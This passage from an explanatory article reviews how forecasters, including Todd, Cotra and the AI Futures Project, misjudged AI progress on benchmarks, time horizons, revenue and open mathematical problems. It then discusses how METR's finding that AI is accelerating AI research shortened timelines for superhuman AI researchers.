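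Todd attributes his errors to two causes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he did not know whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old pace and the new one. He also thought about benchmark scores in terms of points gained rather than ratios. Early in a benchmark's life, a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings, so a forecaster who adds the same two points each time will expect far too little.

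Todd's scoring is biased towards finding forecasts that were too low. By October, AI may already have beaten a forecast for December 2026, but nobody can confirm that it has fallen short until the year ends. Todd's own forecast that the leading companies' revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026 may still prove too high. This bias doesn't affect the results for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, where AI had beaten the forecasts before 2026 began, but it makes the claim that almost everyone underestimated the pace of progress somewhat less certain. Todd also notes that most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

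### When would AI solve a great open problem?

The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences answered another survey in the AI Impacts series. According to Todd, their median date for AI solving a major unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems.

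A researcher whose middle guess was 2054 might still have given some chance to 2026, and the published median doesn't show how much. The wording of earlier surveys in the series also shifted answers by years. Even so, 2054 was a poor central guess for something that happened less than two years after the guess was made. The respondents had published in the field, so a lack of technical training can't explain their mistake, though probably few of them specialised in using AI for mathematics.

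Even Todd, who follows AI closely, gave only a 7% chance to such a result by December 2027. He had expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having a new idea. He names former Google head Eric Schmidt as one of the few people who predicted the change. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, had called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

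### The forecast that ran ahead of events

Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over the work of AI research and reaches superintelligence within about three years. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who worked on the scenario, later graded its predictions for 2025 by comparing actual progress on each quantity with progress in the scenario. They estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, so a change that takes a year in the scenario would take about 18 months. In July 2026, with more data, they raised the estimate to about 75%.

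Progress on SWE-Bench Verified was again slower than expected. The top score in the scenario is 85% by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario. But its annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of the year, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. By September 2026 the revenue gap had widened. Todd compares Anthropic's revenue of about $65 billion with the $38 billion that the leading company earns in the scenario.

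The overall percentage depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%, and their median was 84%, though Lifland and Kokotajlo consider this a worse measure. The time horizon result also depends on the curve used. Progress was at 66% of the pace in the graph the project first published, which contained an error, and at 104% of the pace in a central run of the underlying model. The low score for how much AI speeds up AI research comes mainly from a lower estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work, but they published the individual results for others to check.

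Unlike the survey medians, *AI 2027* described the course of events its creators thought most likely, which Todd points out was faster than their median. Events can therefore move more slowly than the scenario without showing that its creators were overconfident. Todd estimates that events have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, and he ranks it among the most accurate forecasts he examined.

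## Does a record of underestimation justify shorter timelines?

Getting from Cotra's 2023 post to an earlier date for advanced AI takes an argument with four steps:

1. Forecasters have repeatedly expected less progress than AI made.
2. The causes are still present: forecasters start from current scores and don't allow for growth in spending.
3. Forecasts should therefore move towards faster progress.
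4. People should therefore expect advanced AI sooner.

Cotra's post argues for the first three steps, though only for the next couple of years and with spending as the main cause. The idea that forecasters anchor on current scores comes more from later explanations, such as Todd's account of his own errors. Readers have to draw the conclusion about advanced AI themselves, as Bengio did.

### Cotra's own forecasts

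Cotra's recent forecasts are a useful test because she knew this record well and was trying to learn from it. She finished third out of 421 people in the AI Digest's survey for 2025, but her forecasts were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, where OpenAI announced its o3 result about a week after she answered. She forecast $17 billion in revenue, far below the result of about $30 billion, partly because the survey gave a low starting figure. As she pointed out in January 2026, this was the reverse of the usual view that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate real-world usefulness. Raising all her forecasts would have made most of her benchmark forecasts worse.

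On 14 January 2026, she forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and her 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. If a horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year. In the footnotes to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra works out what different trends would have implied:

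| Trend | Doubling time | Five hours becomes, after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 16 hours |
| From 2024 | 118 days | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours |

Cotra had used a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, which gives 20 hours, and added a little in case progress had sped up. Both faster trends gave figures above her 80th percentile. She concluded that she should have extrapolated from the previous year instead of the previous seven.

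By March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks hard enough for the model. Of the 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once in six attempts and four every time. METR had timed people on only five of the 19 and estimated the times for the rest. In May METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this set of tasks.

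Cotra now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. Her new figure is close to a continuation of the 2025 trend. A horizon of 12 hours in early February, doubling every 3.5 months, would reach about 100 hours by the end of December. Starting from the ends of the confidence interval instead gives about 45 and 550 hours.

METR published new measurements in November, using a new test that includes much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. If a work week means 40 hours, Cotra's January median was too low, but the horizon would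 need almost five more months at that pace to reach 100 hours, so her March guess may turn out too high.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend that includes the easier range is therefore a poor guide to later progress.

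Several of Cotra's other forecasts for 2026 were also too low. She was about 80% confident that AI would still be unable to write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September went well beyond that standard. She expected about one in five such predictions to fail, so this miss alone doesn't show that she was overconfident. But she also expected a FrontierMath score of about 80%, which models had passed by September. She expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $110 billion in December, and OpenAI and Anthropic had nearly reached that without xAI by July.

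One of her more extreme possibilities looks unlikely this year. In January she gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, so that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than a quarter. In a summary of its tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate such research. If this doesn't happen by the end of the year, that would be consistent with her 10% forecast.

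### Have forecasters already corrected?

Forecasters who have already corrected for past underestimates shouldn't correct for them again. The results for 2023 fell near the middle of Steinhardt's forecast distributions, and the AI Digest's respondents were close on several benchmarks for 2025. On this view, the underestimates of 2021 and 2022 are a reason to distrust forecasts from those years, but not necessarily current ones.

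Some people had already overestimated the pace of AI progress. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls finding reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, perhaps reaching a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Todd also found that AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and that their predictions for the next six months would have done well if readers had allowed six to 18 months.

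But the errors of 2026 are strong evidence that any correction was incomplete. Most of LEAP's panelists expected too little progress on FrontierMath, even though they answered long after the 2022 surprises. Cotra had just found that her benchmark forecasts for 2025 were too high, and her next ones were too low, so the direction of one year's error was a poor guide to the next. Her lesson, to give more weight to recent growth, is more useful than a general rule to expect more progress, but Greenblatt's case shows that expectations of a sudden acceleration can be wrong too.

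### Benchmarks and real work

A forecaster can accept faster benchmark progress and still doubt that advanced AI is close. Cotra debated this with Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (April 2025). They disagree mainly about how much AI can learn before people use it for real work.

Narayanan argued that AI has to learn to handle unusual cases inside real organisations, which takes time. People are also slow to hand over tasks where mistakes have serious consequences. A research assistant that writes a flawed summary does less damage than a shopping agent that buys the wrong thing, so a model can do a task long before it is reliable enough for people to trust it. He expected AI to transform the economy gradually, over decades.

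Cotra thought that skills learned from games, code and simulations might transfer to messier work. She also thought poor reliability may come from lacking one or two abilities, such as noticing one's own mistakes and learning from a few examples. If AI acquired those, it might become reliable without years of practice in each job. She worried, too, that companies would use AI mainly to improve AI, so outsiders would see little change until late in the process.

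They agreed on some evidence that would matter. Narayanan said he would be impressed if a lab developed a real-world skill, such as planning a wedding, mostly without real-world practice. A general personal assistant that worked well enough for him to use would also change his view considerably. So would evidence that AI companies were letting AI make decisions across broad areas of their work.

AI revenue in 2025 was higher than expected, which is evidence that benchmark progress has had significant practical value. But customers can pay for help with parts of a job, so revenue doesn't measure how close AI is to doing the whole job.

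Data from inside AI companies suggest that AI's time horizon is much shorter in real work than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based estimates with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models in September, Naam puts the benchmark-based horizon at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes. Naam reconstructed the 26.7 hours from a broader index of benchmark scores, as METR had not measured it directly. Critics have also objected that some of the real tasks may have been impossible.

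Even a large gap would delay advanced AI only modestly if it stayed constant. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at one doubling every 3.6 months. Naam's more important finding is therefore that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. If that continues, the delay will keep growing, but four months of data from one company are not much to establish a trend.

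Tests of judgment also give mixed results. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capabilities index, met Epoch AI's standard for employees on tasks from its own work.

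### From faster progress to an earlier date

Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster expects advanced AI in 20 years and then learns that progress is 1.5 times as fast as expected. If the amount of progress needed stays the same, the remaining time falls to 20 ÷ 1.5, or about 13 years. If the amount needed also turns out to be 1.5 times as large, the forecast stays at 20 years. The drop to 13 years also depends on the faster pace lasting. A single jump that puts AI three years ahead of schedule would reduce the forecast to 17 years.

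A surprising benchmark result can change estimates of both how fast AI is progressing and how far it still has to go. After MATH scores jumped in 2022, AI still could not do most jobs. Someone who had treated success on MATH as a sign that advanced AI was near should have concluded that progress was faster than expected, but also that the test measured less of the remaining distance than they had thought. Cotra's 2023 evidence is mostly about the speed of progress.

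Adopting the long-term views of the most accurate short-term forecasters doesn't solve the problem either. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute compared XPT participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their beliefs about risks to humanity by 2100, and found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant. Those beliefs are about catastrophe rather than when AI will arrive, and many of the questions had nothing to do with AI, so the result doesn't rule out a link between accuracy on AI and better timelines. A more direct test will come in 2030. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broadly capable AI, exists, while the experts gave 9%.

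### How timelines moved, and why

| Forecasters and date | What they forecast | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI | About 2050 |
| Cotra, August 2022 | Transformative AI | About 2040 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2060 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | The same | 2047 |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists, if this happens before 2100 | 2050 |
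| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |

Cotra shortened her timelines a year before she wrote "Language models surprised us". One reason was that she had begun to picture a lower bar for transformative AI, namely models good enough at programming and research to greatly speed up AI research. Another was that deep learning had kept improving with scale without hitting a major obstacle.

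The AI Impacts median for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in between, so surprise is a plausible cause, but the medians don't show why respondents changed their minds. The surveys also included a question about when machines could fully automate every occupation. That median moved from 2164 to 2116, which is still 69 years later than the median for the first question. Because the answers to two such similar questions are so far apart, the 13-year shift is hard to interpret.

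LEAP's dates are conditional on most panelists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 under that condition is roughly a 40% chance overall. The panel defines AGI as AI that beats strong professionals at 90% or more of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked panelists to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Nine months after the first survey, the experts' average had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Progress had changed their views somewhat, but most participants' ratings stayed within one point of their earlier ones.

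The shift in November 2026 was much larger and had a more specific cause. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's AI progress had roughly doubled in pace, and thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

Cotra explains why this matters in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes from better algorithms as well as more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve roughly two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Those improvements take both research labor and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so labor must increase by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or about four to nine times. Since easier ideas run out sooner when research speeds up, she guesses that AI now has to make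 researchers about ten times as fast. Anthropic staff informally report a figure of about 12. If better AI continues to accelerate research, her naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The figure of ten is sensitive to Cotra's assumptions. If labor accounted for two-thirds of algorithmic progress instead of half, the first estimate would fall from 4–9 to about 3–5. The evidence is also hard to check, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and much of that material had several plausible interpretations. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version.

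Narayanan raised a different objection when Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research AI performs. He argues that automating tasks does not automatically speed up progress. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code but release software only moderately faster, and the benefit to users is unclear. He expects people to remain a bottleneck because some essential work is too hard to specify as a task. METR's estimate is more directly relevant than a count of automated tasks because it concerns the pace of progress, but that makes the missing evidence more important.

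The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down a great deal. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Previously, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave only a 50% chance before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

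They name METR's assessment as the biggest single reason. They calculate from it that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, and even their most aggressive model had implied less than a 4% chance of that by November. This is an argument from underestimation, but the quantity they underestimated directly affects their forecast. If AI is already accelerating AI research more than they expected, their model will predict a superhuman researcher sooner, whereas an unexpectedly high MATH score has no such direct effect.

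The date still depends on the method. Their simpler extrapolations mostly give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The full model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match the new acceleration estimate. The prediction moves later when they add their estimate of a smaller acceleration in May. They published quickly and warned that the modeling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.
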